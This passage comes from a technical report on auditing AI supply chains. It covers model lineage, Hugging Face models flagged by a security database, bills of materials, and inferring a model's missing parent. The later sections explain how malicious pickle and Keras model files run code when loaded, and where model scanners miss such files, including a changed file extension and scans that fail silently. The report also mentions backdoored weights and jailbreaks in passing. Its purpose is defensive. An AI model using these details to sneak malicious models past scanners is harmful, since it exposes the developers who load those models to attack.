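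- 21% of the fine-tuned models with a recorded parent also have a recorded grandparent.
- 6% have a recorded great-grandparent.

For the other 79%, checking the model and its parent covers every recorded ancestor. Stopping at depth two would therefore cover most of the known lineage of most fine-tuned models, but would miss much of the dependency tree in Maven.

Laufer and colleagues left adapters and quantised copies out of these counts because few people build further models on them. But such models often come at the end of a lineage, and including them could raise or lower the shares. For example, if someone fine-tunes a base model and someone else quantises the result, the quantised copy has a grandparent but doesn't appear in the fine-tuning counts.

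Most of the model family trees that Ma and colleagues traced had a depth of zero, one or two, where zero means that the model has no recorded derivatives. But they found one lineage that extends 40 generations from Cohere's c4ai-command-r-v01, so an application that ran the last model in that lineage would depend on the original at depth 41. Lineages from two much older models, GPT-2 and T5-small, run to more than 15 generations. Laufer and colleagues also found some lineages of nearly 40 generations.

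Missing records make lineages look shorter than they are. If five models form a chain and the third has no recorded parent, the records show a chain of two and a separate chain of three. The last model appears to have two ancestors when it has four. All the shares above are therefore minimum estimates of how often a model has deeper ancestors.

They also treat every model alike, regardless of how many people use it. Weighting by downloads would better reflect real exposure, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* has download records for 851,000 models. But its annotators recorded parents for only 2,875 of them, all of which were among the 200 most downloaded models in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. These models received 49.6% of all downloads, so the sample covers popular models well but provides little information about the rest.

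Even so, copies and conversions are becoming more important. Quantised models received 12.2% of the downloads in this sample in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. Groups that repackage other developers' models, such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. A team that downloads one of these copies may think of it as the original, but the original is at depth two. If the original is itself fine-tuned, its base model is at depth three.

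Records for datasets are much less complete. Ma and colleagues identified 2,406 datasets behind the applications and their models, but could link only 68 of them, less than 3%, to another dataset. None of those links went further than one step. This probably reflects poor documentation more than a real lack of reuse.

### Short lineages and large families

A model family can be very large even when its lineage is short. Ma and colleagues started with the 2,975 models in their applications and searched for the models' ancestors and everything fine-tuned from them, which gave 109,211 models in total. The families of 161 starting models, each more than 100 models wide, accounted for 98,436 of these (90.1%), and 26 families were more than 1,000 models wide.

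The 90.1% applies only to families that include a model from one of the applications, not to all of Hugging Face, where most models have no recorded relatives. Still, it means that a flaw in a popular base model could affect hundreds or thousands of derivatives if it survives the changes their makers made. In separate experiments, researchers have tested whether flaws survive such changes.

The share of those derivatives that a search for direct children would find depends on the shape of the family. Laufer and colleagues describe many of the trees as broadcasts, in which one model has many children but few of them have children of their own. The search finds most of such a family. It would miss 88% of the derivatives of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model that Laufer and colleagues use as an illustration. At the time of their study, Granite had 146 recorded derivatives over several generations,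 but only 18 were its direct children. Five of the 18 were fine-tuned models and the rest were quantised copies. The other 128 derivatives all descended from two of the fine-tuned models.

A package can depend on many others at once, so the number of dependencies grows quickly with depth. In the Maven data of Mir and colleagues, packages with three levels of dependencies had a median of 24 dependencies. A fine-tuned model with three generations of ancestors has only three ancestors, unless one of them was made by merging several models. An auditor who starts from a deployed system therefore usually has many packages to check but only a few models.

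An auditor who starts from a flaw has to find everything that depends on the flawed package or model. A popular package and a popular base model can both have thousands of dependents, but the base model's dependents are harder to find because their authors often don't name the model they built on.

### Where people use flagged models

Family trees show where a flaw could spread, but not whether any model has one. Nguyen and colleagues started instead from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's Insights DB, a security database, had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover code that runs when someone loads the file, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, and backdoors built into a model's architecture. They don't cover bad behaviour that a model learned in training, so the study can't show how such behaviour spreads.

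Nguyen and colleagues looked for the flagged models in four places:

| Place | Flagged models found there | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Model lineages | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

By these counts, people use flagged models directly in their code far more often than they build other models on them. That fits how most of these flaws work, since code hidden in a model file may not reach the model's derivatives.

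Code can mention a flagged model without being at risk. The model with the most mentions, 976 across 350 repositories, is a tiny one Hugging Face made for testing software. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also examined how programs load the flagged models. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, and focused on five widely used machine-learning libraries. They found 553 places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw, with the relevant safeguard missing or switched off. This count is closer to a measure of function-level reach than the count of mentions is, although the researchers read the code without running it.

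The study's main example is distilbert-student, the text classifier described earlier whose fine-tuned versions mostly kept the older file format. Leaving aside models made for testing, it was the flagged model with the most mentions: 594 of them, in 449 repositories. It also appeared in 82 applications on Spaces. One of the repositories belongs to activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Its plugin for Hugging Face refers to the model, and the project publishes its code as a container image, a ready-to-run bundle of software. A company that runs this image has activepieces at depth one and the flagged model at depth two:

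company's system → activepieces → distilbert-student

A list of the models the company itself chose wouldn't include distilbert-student. The risk to the company depends on whether its copy of the tool ever loads the flagged file.

### Children of flagged models

The 419 child models come from a small number of families. Ultralytics/YOLO11, which detects objects in images, is the parent of 100. Another 106 come from three other models, including 24 from distilbert-student. Those 24 account for 11,925 of the 22,963 downloads across all the child models.

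The database had flagged 43 of the 419 children, or about 10%. The rate for models in general is much lower: by April 2025 the database covered about 1.4 million model repositories, so 16,977 flagged models would be roughly 1.2%. Inheritance may explain some of the difference, but children could also set off warnings just by keeping their parent's older file format, without inheriting anything dangerous.

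The other 376 children are not necessarily safe. A model can lack a flag because a scanner found nothing or because no scanner ever examined it. Most of distilbert-student's children had not been scanned. An auditor should record such models as "not scanned" and keep them separate from models that have passed a scan. If half of the 376 were unscanned, for example, the share of scanned children with flags would rise from 10% to about 19%.

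Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,765 have at least one named parent, and Nguyen and colleagues report that 57 of these have a parent that is also flagged. (This should equal the 43 flagged children, since both count flagged models with a flagged parent, but the paper does not explain the difference.) On either figure, at least 98% of the flagged models with a named parent have no flagged parent. Their problems probably arose when someone made or saved the model, or came from a parent that nobody had scanned. Checking a model's ancestors therefore cannot replace scanning the file that a system loads.

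The count of 419 covers only direct children of flagged models, so it includes a grandchild only if the grandchild's parent is also flagged. Most of the children are not flagged, so the total leaves out most of their derivatives.

In Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning data, a fine-tuned model with a recorded parent has, on average, about 0.21 recorded children of its own. At that rate, the 419 children would have about 90 children between them, some of which the total already includes. The real number could be far from 90, since a few popular children can account for most of a family. For example, two of Granite's children had 128 descendants between them.

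## Listing the components of an AI system and the links between them

Before an auditor can look for inherited flaws, someone has to list what the system contains. The list needs each component's exact version, because advisories apply to particular versions. It also needs the links between components, because without them the auditor can't tell how indirect each dependency is.

An imaginary customer-support assistant runs in a container, a sealed bundle of software and settings. It loads a quantised language model with an adapter, looks up orders through a tool server, and sends replies to another company's hosted model for translation.

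### Building the inventory

The auditor first specifies which version of the assistant the list describes by recording the container image's digest, a short hash of the image's contents that changes if anything in the image changes. The auditor also records the settings the team uses to start the container, because these often determine which model and tool servers the assistant uses.

The next components to list are packages, and a lock file records the exact version of each one, including transitive dependencies. Some lock files also record which package required which. If the assistant's lock file doesn't, the auditor can recover the links from each installed package's declared requirements. Listing the packages in the running container is also useful, since someone may have installed a package by hand or built the image from an older lock file. If the two lists differ, the container's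 list shows what is deployed.

For each model, the auditor records a hash of the weights file, the repository it came from and the exact revision. A name is not enough, because a quantised copy often shares its name with the original and a publisher can replace the files behind a name. The auditor then looks up the model's declared parent, that parent's own parent, and so on until a model names none. Most recorded lineages end within a few steps. The assistant's might look like this, with the base model at depth three:

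assistant → quantised copy → fine-tuned model → base model

A hash identifies one file. Fine-tuning, quantising or converting a model produces a new file with a new hash, so hashes can't show that two models are related.

The adapter gets its own entry, with a hash and a link to the exact base model it needs. Datasets get entries too, including any documents that the assistant searches while it runs. Some model repositories contain Python code, which Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs if the developer has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. This code isn't a package, so it doesn't appear in the lock file. The auditor has to search for the setting and record the revision of the code.

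Tool servers and hosted services come last, and a package list contains little information about them. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program with two agents. One can search the web and hand its task to the other, which can send email through a remote MCP server. The developer creates these links by passing lists of tools and handoffs to an agent framework, so an analysis of ordinary function calls can miss them. AgentFlow reads code written for five such frameworks and draws a graph of agents, models, tools and the links between them. The graph shows what the program allows, which may be more than an agent does in any one run.

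For each tool server, the auditor records the package and version, or the web address if the server runs elsewhere. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes also recording each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Agents read the descriptions when they choose a tool, so a new description can change an agent's behaviour even if no package changes. None of these records show run-time links between tools, so the auditor needs logs of real runs to find them.

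### Evidence for each link

Some links bring in upstream changes automatically, so a fix or an attack can arrive without any action by the team. Others keep the old component until someone rebuilds the system or remakes the model.

| Link | Evidence | What the evidence misses | How an upstream change arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| System to pinned package | Lock file, running container | Code copied from other projects | After a rebuild |
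| System to package installed at each start | Launch command, running process | The version used in earlier runs | Automatically, at the next start |
| System to stored model file | File hash | How the publisher made the model | After someone replaces the file |
| System to model downloaded by name | Code, settings, download cache | Earlier files under the same name | Automatically, at the next download |
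| Fine-tuned, quantised or merged model to parent | `base_model` field, model card | Parents that the author left out or got wrong | After someone remakes the model |
| Adapter to base model | Adapter's settings file | Often the exact revision | When the system loads a new copy of the base model |
| Distilled model to teacher | Model card, research paper | Teachers that the author did not name | After someone repeats the distillation |
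| Model to training dataset | Model card | Unnamed datasets, later edits to named ones | After retraining |
| Model to code in its repository | Repository files, loading settings | Files that this code downloads in turn | Automatically, unless the developer fixed the revision |
| Agent to local tool server | Agent's settings and code | Links that arise only at run time | As for packages |
| System to remote tool server or hosted model | Settings, network logs | Almost everything behind the address | Automatically, perhaps without notice |
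| Project to copied code | Comments in the file, code comparison | Heavily edited copies | After someone edits the copy |

The auditor should record how the system gets its packages as well as which ones are present. A list made an hour before the MCP server fetched the malicious litellm release would have shown a safe version.

Some components also take more work to rebuild than others. Installing a corrected package may take minutes, but correcting a fine-tuned model may mean repeating the fine-tuning on a corrected parent model.

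### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, versions and dependencies. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes both as formal standards and explains that bills of materials designed for ordinary software do not cover everything in an AI system.

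Both formats have since gained fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for details such as training settings, performance measures and known limitations. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fills in these fields. If a model's licence is unclear, the tool enters `NoAssertion`, SPDX's marker for a value that the bill's author does not vouch for. CycloneDX can hold a model card, training parameters and the origin of the data. Both formats can also record that one component descends from another, so the file can list a model's parents if they are known.

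Government guidance has moved in the same direction. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the idea in June 2025. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a voluntary list of minimum elements, in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For an audit of inherited flaws, the most useful elements are:

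- the model's version, identifier and file hash
- its lineage, including any model used for fine-tuning or distillation
- each dataset's hash and origin, and any dataset it largely derives from
- the outside services that the system calls, and how data moves between components.

The lineage element is part of the model's general description, along with its abilities and limitations. A developer could therefore follow the guidance by naming the parent in a sentence, but a program may not be able to match that name to another entry. An auditor who commissions a bill should ask for each parent to be listed as a separate component with its own identifier.

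The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries revised the baseline for all software in July 2026. The 2021 baseline had called only for top-level dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for all components, including transitive dependencies at any depth, as well as file hashes and a new bill with each release.

The CISA guidance adds no fields for AI, and its definition of a dependency fits models poorly. Under that definition, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. An adapter needs its base model to operate, but a fully fine-tuned model runs without its parent, so a bill of materials could omit the parent and still follow the definition. The G7 definition also covers a component that is largely derived from another, so an auditor of AI systems should use that one.

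Neither document creates a legal duty, but CISA notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation.

### How accurate the generators are

Most teams produce bills of materials with a generator, a program that reads a project's files and writes the list. For packages, the result depends heavily on which files the generator can read. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, on 65 Python lock files. Both found all 1,997 dependencies and added no false ones. The correct answers came from the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools read lock files correctly, but not whether the files matched what anyone had deployed.

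Results are worse for projects in general. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) checked generators against a set of Python projects whose dependencies had been established separately. The tool gh-sbom gave the right version for 66.6% of packages. Both gh-sbom and another tool, cdxgen, were among the better ones at finding packages, yet they agreed on only about 33% of packages in a wider comparison of Python projects. One cause of missing packages was that some projects list their dependencies in a file with an unusual name, such as `install.txt`, which the tools may not recognise.

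The next stage of the audit depends on the versions listed in the bill of materials. If a listed version is newer than the one installed, the audit can miss a known flaw. If it is older, the team may spend time on a flaw it has already fixed.

A longer component list is not necessarily more accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four component-list generators with the full set of dependencies reported by each language's own installation tools. For Python and Java, GitHub's generator listed more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's found a larger share of the real dependencies and listed fewer false ones.

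For models, the main problem is that publishers leave out so much information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran OWASP's bill-of-materials generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores its own output for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100. Even that overstates completeness, since 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every bill had. The average for the model-card fields, which hold most of the information specific to AI, was under 20%.

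About 73% of the bills named a licence and 39% named a dataset. Only 211 models had a description the researchers counted as meaningful. These figures measure only whether a field is filled in, so a bill that named the wrong dataset would count the same as one that named the right one.

Developers can produce a better bill of materials if they write it while they train the model. Pepe and colleagues' tool copies settings and results directly from MLflow, a program that records training runs, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. In a small test on eight open-source projects, the researchers graded the tool's output themselves, rating 59% of the 124 fields as perfect and 32% as good. The fields copied from structured records were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details or lost context, so an auditor should check any field it wrote.

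### Finding a missing parent

If a model's author didn't name a parent model, the weights may still show which model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a model's weights tend to be closer to its parent's than to other models'. A program measures the distance between two models by subtracting one's weights from the other's, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. It then links all the models into a tree with the smallest total distance between linked models.

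Suppose models A and B are 1.0 apart, B and C are 1.0 apart, and A and C are 1.4 apart. The shortest tree joins A to B and B to C. But distance is the same in both directions, so A or C could be the original, or B could be the parent of both. If the auditor knows that A is the base model, the order must be A → B → C.

When the base model is unknown, the program needs another way to tell which model was derived from which. MoTHer, a method that Horwitz and colleagues published in 2025, uses the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values they contain.

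Measuring the distance between two models' weights won't reveal that one was distilled from the other, because a distilled model copies none of its teacher's weights. A merged model has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit in a tree that gives each model only one parent. The auditor also needs access to the weights, which the provider of a closed model doesn't release.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to infer which models were fine-tuned from which without using the models' weights. Their method uses log-likelihoods, which measure the probability a model assigns to a text. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to examples from that task, and models later derived from it tend to inherit the increase.

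Their main method, TRACE-Edge, compares every possible parent with every possible child. For each task, it calculates how much more probable the child finds the examples than the candidate parent does. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only, the one used to make the child. The score for a pair is therefore:

score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the biggest loss)

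Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths, then fine-tunes that maths model on translation. Compared with the maths model, the final model gains 0.5 on translation and nothing elsewhere, which gives a score of 0.5. Compared with the base model, it gains 0.8 on maths and 0.5 on translation, which gives a score of only 0.3. The method therefore correctly selects the maths model as the parent. It scores every pair of models this way and picks the tree with the highest total.

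To test this, the researchers trained 25 family trees of models, so that they knew every true parent. They used five designs and trained each one five times. Four designs had seven models each and one had nine, with base models from the Llama and Qwen families. In the main tests, the researchers gave each method the identity of the base model. The table shows the share of the other models whose parent each method identified correctly.

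| Method | What it needs from the models | With the training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that every parent is the base model | Nothing | 32% | 32% |
| Tree from differences in output | Outputs | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set, a simpler version | Log-likelihoods | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | Log-likelihoods | 74% | 56% |

An auditor tracing a flaw will rarely have the exact training examples, so the last column is more realistic. In that column, TRACE-Edge identified the wrong parent for 44% of the models. On the trees built from the larger Llama model, it was right only 23% of the time, which is worse than always guessing that the base model is the parent.

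For reference, the researchers also built trees from the distances between the models' weights. These trees contained every true link in all 25 cases but did not show the links' directions, which would follow from the known base model. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore compare them first.

Even that perfect result comes from favourable conditions. Every model in each family was present, none was a merge, and the researchers used the same training settings within each tree. On Hugging Face, the true parent may be private or deleted, and the nearest remaining model could then be a grandparent or a sibling. An auditor should mark each inferred parent as inferred and note the method used. If the weights point to a different parent from the one the author declared, the auditor should list both in the inventory until someone establishes which is correct.

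### Copied code

Developers sometimes copy a file from another project instead of installing that project as a package. The copy includes any flaws in the original file but does not add an entry to the lock file, so a package-based generator cannot detect that the two projects share code.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw in inference servers, the programs that run AI models and answer requests. The report, which The Hacker News covered in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025), begins with Meta's Llama Stack. The server received messages through the networking library ZeroMQ and opened them with pickle, which can run code as it loads data. It did not check who had sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

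Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024, but Oligo then found nearly the same code in several other servers, including vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Some developers had copied whole files with few changes. SGLang's developers noted at the top of the vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's developers had borrowed from both projects for Max Server.

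Each project had to fix its own copy. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM received fixes in May 2025, seven months after Meta's fix, and Max Server received one in June. When Oligo published its report, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none.

An auditor matching package names would have had trouble finding the copies. The advisory CVE-2025-30165 names vLLM, so it wouldn't match a system running SGLang's copy of the file. ZeroMQ's Python library would appear in the package list, but updating it wouldn't help, because the mistake was in how the servers used it.

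Searching the source code works better. Oligo searched for calls to `recv_pyobj()`, the function that deserialises incoming messages with pickle. An auditor can search the same way for any flaw with a recognisable pattern, and for comments such as "adapted from" or "copied from". Comparing file hashes finds exact copies but misses edited ones.

CISA suggests that an auditor who finds a copy record it as if it were a local fork (a separate version of the original project) and link it to the program that contains it. The SGLang file would then have its own entry, marked as derived from vLLM, so a later search for vLLM would find it.

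### Models with unknown ancestry

Some links will stay missing because the provider has published nothing about them. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps 262 datasets, models and applications, but its table lists no dependencies for GPT-4 or Claude, although both models must have had training data. The paper calls such undisclosed components "dark matter" because they must exist, but the public knows essentially nothing about them.

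An empty field is risky in an audit because a program may read it as "no dependencies". The auditor should add a placeholder for each component that must exist and link it to the model. Bommasani and colleagues' software similarly added a stub to the graph when a model's listed dependency was undocumented.

CISA also asks authors to distinguish information they do not know from information they are withholding. Both can apply to the same model. A provider that knows the parent but won't name it should write "withheld" in its own bill, while an outside auditor with no answer should write "unknown". For the assistant's hosted translation model, the auditor's entry might look like this:

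| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provider, model name and address | As in the assistant's settings |
| Version | The dated version, or "unknown" if the provider gives only a general name |
| File hash | Unknown: no access to the file |
| Parent model | Placeholder: unknown |
| Training datasets | Placeholder: unknown |
| Packages used by the service | Placeholder: unknown |
| Date checked | The date, since the provider can change the service at any time |

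A downloadable model with an empty `base_model` field needs the same placeholder. The auditor should enter "none" only if the publisher states that it trained the model from scratch.

CISA wants a bill of materials to be complete enough that, if a flawed component isn't listed, the recipient can conclude the flaw doesn't affect them. A full package list can support that conclusion for packages. But if a model's parent is unknown, the auditor has to record the result as undetermined and ask the provider about the flaw.

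## Matching components to known flaws

An auditor finds known flaws by comparing the list of components with public advisories. This works best for packages, because their advisories name a product and its versions. Few model files have advisories, so the auditor scans them for dangerous code. A weakness in a model's behaviour usually has neither an advisory nor an agreed test.

### From advisory to match

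Auditors mostly use three public databases:

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a unique number. The non-profit organisation MITRE manages the programme and CISA oversees it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Approved organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers.
- **OSV** gathers advisories for open-source packages into one format, which records the registry, the package's exact name, and the versions that introduced and fixed the flaw.
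- **The GitHub Advisory Database** links flaws to packages in registries such as PyPI and npm, under its own GHSA identifiers.

The same flaw often appears in all three databases. Each entry usually lists its counterparts as aliases, and the auditor should merge matching entries to avoid counting one flaw three times.

CVE-2025-1550 is a known flaw in the machine-learning library Keras. Keras saves a model as an archive containing `config.json`, a file that describes the model's layers. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that Keras barely checked what a "layer" was. They wrote a `config.json` that named `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs, as a layer. Loading the model ran their command, even with Keras's "safe mode" switched on. Keras 3.9 fixed this by allowing imports only from a short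 list of trusted modules.

Suppose the inventory contains this entry:

`pkg:pypi/keras@3.8.0`

The package URL, or PURL, `pkg:pypi/keras@3.8.0` puts the registry, name and version in one string. A matching program checks that an advisory covers the PyPI package keras, then checks whether the affected range includes 3.8.0. Here it does, so the program marks the component as flawed.

Updating to 3.9 would remove that match but not the one for CVE-2025-9905, which Keras fixed in version 3.11.3. For that flaw, Digregorio and colleagues also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when loading models in the older HDF5 format.

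| Installed version | CVE-2025-1550 | CVE-2025-9905 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8.0 | Match | Match |
| 3.9.0 | No match | Match |
| 3.11.3 | No match | No match |

The second flaw nearly went without an advisory. Google's security team first declined to fix it, saying that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary. The researchers then approached the Keras team, which fixed it. Until someone published the CVE record, a search of the database would have found nothing, although installed copies already had the flaw. A search with no matches therefore shows only that the database had no matching advisory on that date.

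### Wrong ranges and wrong names

If an advisory's range starts too late, the program misses older releases that have the flaw. The start is often harder to establish than the end, because someone has to test or read old code. Keras introduced its current file format in version 2.11 and safe mode in 2.13. A record for CVE-2025-1550 that started at 3.0 would match no 2.x release, whether or not it had the flaw. Such an error could affect many users. Digregorio and colleagues found that 2.x releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most 3.x releases.

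An advisory that lists too wide a range of affected versions causes false matches. If nobody adds the fixed version to the advisory, the program keeps flagging repaired releases. Linux distributions cause a similar problem when they repair an old release but keep its main version number. Software that compares version numbers as text places 3.11.3 before 3.9, because the character 1 comes before 9. If the flaw was fixed in 3.9, the software wrongly flags 3.11.3.

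Wrong package names in advisories can also have large effects. An extra name in the first Log4Shell advisory roughly doubled Google's count of affected packages. A missing name leads to an undercount. For example, an advisory that names only keras won't match tf-keras, a separate PyPI package that contains the older Keras 2 code. No advisory will match copied code that has no package name.

Suppliers have the same difficulty. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers produce false matches that staff must sort out by hand. Olandt recommended putting PURLs in bills of materials and searching for them directly.

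CVE records may also become less complete. NIST's National Vulnerability Database has long added details to them, including standardised product names, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 NIST narrowed the set of records to which it adds these details. An auditor who relies on that database alone may therefore miss flaws whose records lack a usable product name. The CVE Program is trying to improve records at the source through its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. AI companies that join must identify each flawed product by its repository or download, and give affected versions in the most usable form, such as ranges of releases.

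### How loading a model file can run code

As Python follows the instructions in a pickle file, it keeps intermediate values on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent item first. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, show how an attack uses this process:

1. An import instruction fetches a function, such as `posix.system`, which runs operating-system commands.
2. Further instructions put the attacker's command on the stack.
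3. A call instruction takes the function and the command from the stack and runs them.

The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the user may not notice anything. Many harmless models need the same import and call instructions, so a loader that blocked all such instructions would reject those models too.

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these repositories, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

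Safetensors files contain no executable instructions, and *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) classes the format as not vulnerable to code injection. But the format protects only the step of reading the weights. The weights can still contain a backdoor, and other files in the repository can still be dangerous. The program also needs code that defines the model's structure, and that code can be malicious if it comes from an untrusted source.

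Other formats that look like plain data can still be dangerous. Keras and Skops, a library for sharing models, both describe models in JSON, a text format that can't run code by itself. But Digregorio and colleagues found four flaws in how the two libraries turned that text into Python objects, and each let an attacker run code.

### What scanners look for

Most scanners read a model file's instructions without running them and check the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan uses a list of dangerous functions, while Fickling uses a list of permitted ones and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods.

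A function's name is weak evidence of an attack. Attackers can use `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, but many harmless object-detection models use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the repositories they studied, and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` normally. YOLO11, the flagged model with 100 recorded children, also set off all three scanners, although it used the function harmlessly. Some of the 16,977 flagged models may therefore be false alarms, though their flags came from a different database.

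Two newer tools examine what a file does with the functions it imports. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which traces how the file would use each suspicious function and has a language model judge the result. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which loads and runs the model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a password file or connect to another computer.

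### How far scanners agree

Ali and Case tested several tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones:

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's count is low partly because some files labelled malicious in the dataset do no harm. Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 23 ran harmlessly, for example by printing a message, and one contained no attack. Another nine showed no harmful behaviour because they needed Windows or a package missing from the test computer, so running a model can miss an attack that works only under other conditions.

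Some of ModelAudit's false alarms were based on security advisories. It matched harmless collections of weights to a pattern for CVE-2026-24747 and also flagged files because of flaws in particular software versions.

The same scanner can perform very differently in different studies. Ali and Case found that Fickling missed 82 of 84 malicious files, which they attribute to its failure to read some PyTorch archives. Qin and colleagues tested it on 1,051 files, including all 336 from Ali and Case's test, with one relabelled as harmless. Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it managed to scan. The studies may have used different versions, and Qin and colleagues left failed scans out of their error rates. The choice of harmless files also matters, since PickleScan flagged 28.7% of those in the larger set but only 6.3% in the smaller one.

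Leaving out failed scans can make a scanner look much better than it is. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 labelled groups of artificial files. Every verdict ModelScan returned was correct, but it returned verdicts for only 67 groups (49.6%) and failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious ones. ModelAudit returned a verdict for every group and flagged all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

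Using several scanners catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. Hugging Face runs four scanners and shows the most severe result. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attack files several weeks after the CVE records became public. Only one of the four scanners flagged the file exploiting CVE-2025-1550. For two attacks on Skops, two scanners reported no issue and the other two returned "not a pickle" and "not a model". Hugging Face labeled the Skops files "Safe" even though none of the four scanners supported the format.

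The file extension also affected the result. PickleScan missed a malicious pickle file with the extension `.skops` but flagged it when the researchers changed the extension to `.pkl`.

These gaps matter for real attacks. Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield found, so it can't show how many all four tools missed.

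Scanners for agent skills disagree even more. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings from the skill registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three agreed on only 446.

### Why weaknesses in behaviour rarely have advisories

An advisory for a package needs the package's name, the range of affected versions and a description of the fault. A weakness in a model's behaviour is hard to describe in those terms. Models seldom have an ordered series of releases, and a fine-tuned copy has a new name and its own history, so a version range cannot identify which derivatives have the weakness. There may also be no patched version, since correcting the behaviour can mean retraining the model.

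It is also harder to establish that the weakness exists. A model may give a harmful answer to one prompt in 50, and change its answer if the user rewords the prompt. People can disagree about how often the model must fail before the behaviour counts as a flaw.

The CVE programme mostly covers the software around a model. In October 2025 its AI working group presented a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers. The draft covers problems such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads). According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. The programme's July 2026 forum and its pilot for AI companies deal mainly with the growing number of software flaws that AI finds.

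NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for that boundary. If an attacker extracts data by sending a model clever queries, the model is working as designed, and the application is at fault for failing to control access. This makes sense when an application gives a model too much access, but less so when the model is backdoored, because the same weakness can appear in every application that uses the model or its derivatives. Separate advisories for those applications wouldn't help an auditor who searches for the model's name.

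Developers' policies leave further gaps. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and other unwanted model behaviour from its CVE policy, and directs reports of them to other channels. It also generally assigns no CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, so an auditor can't expect a public record of every fault in a hosted model. Among AI vendors, 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

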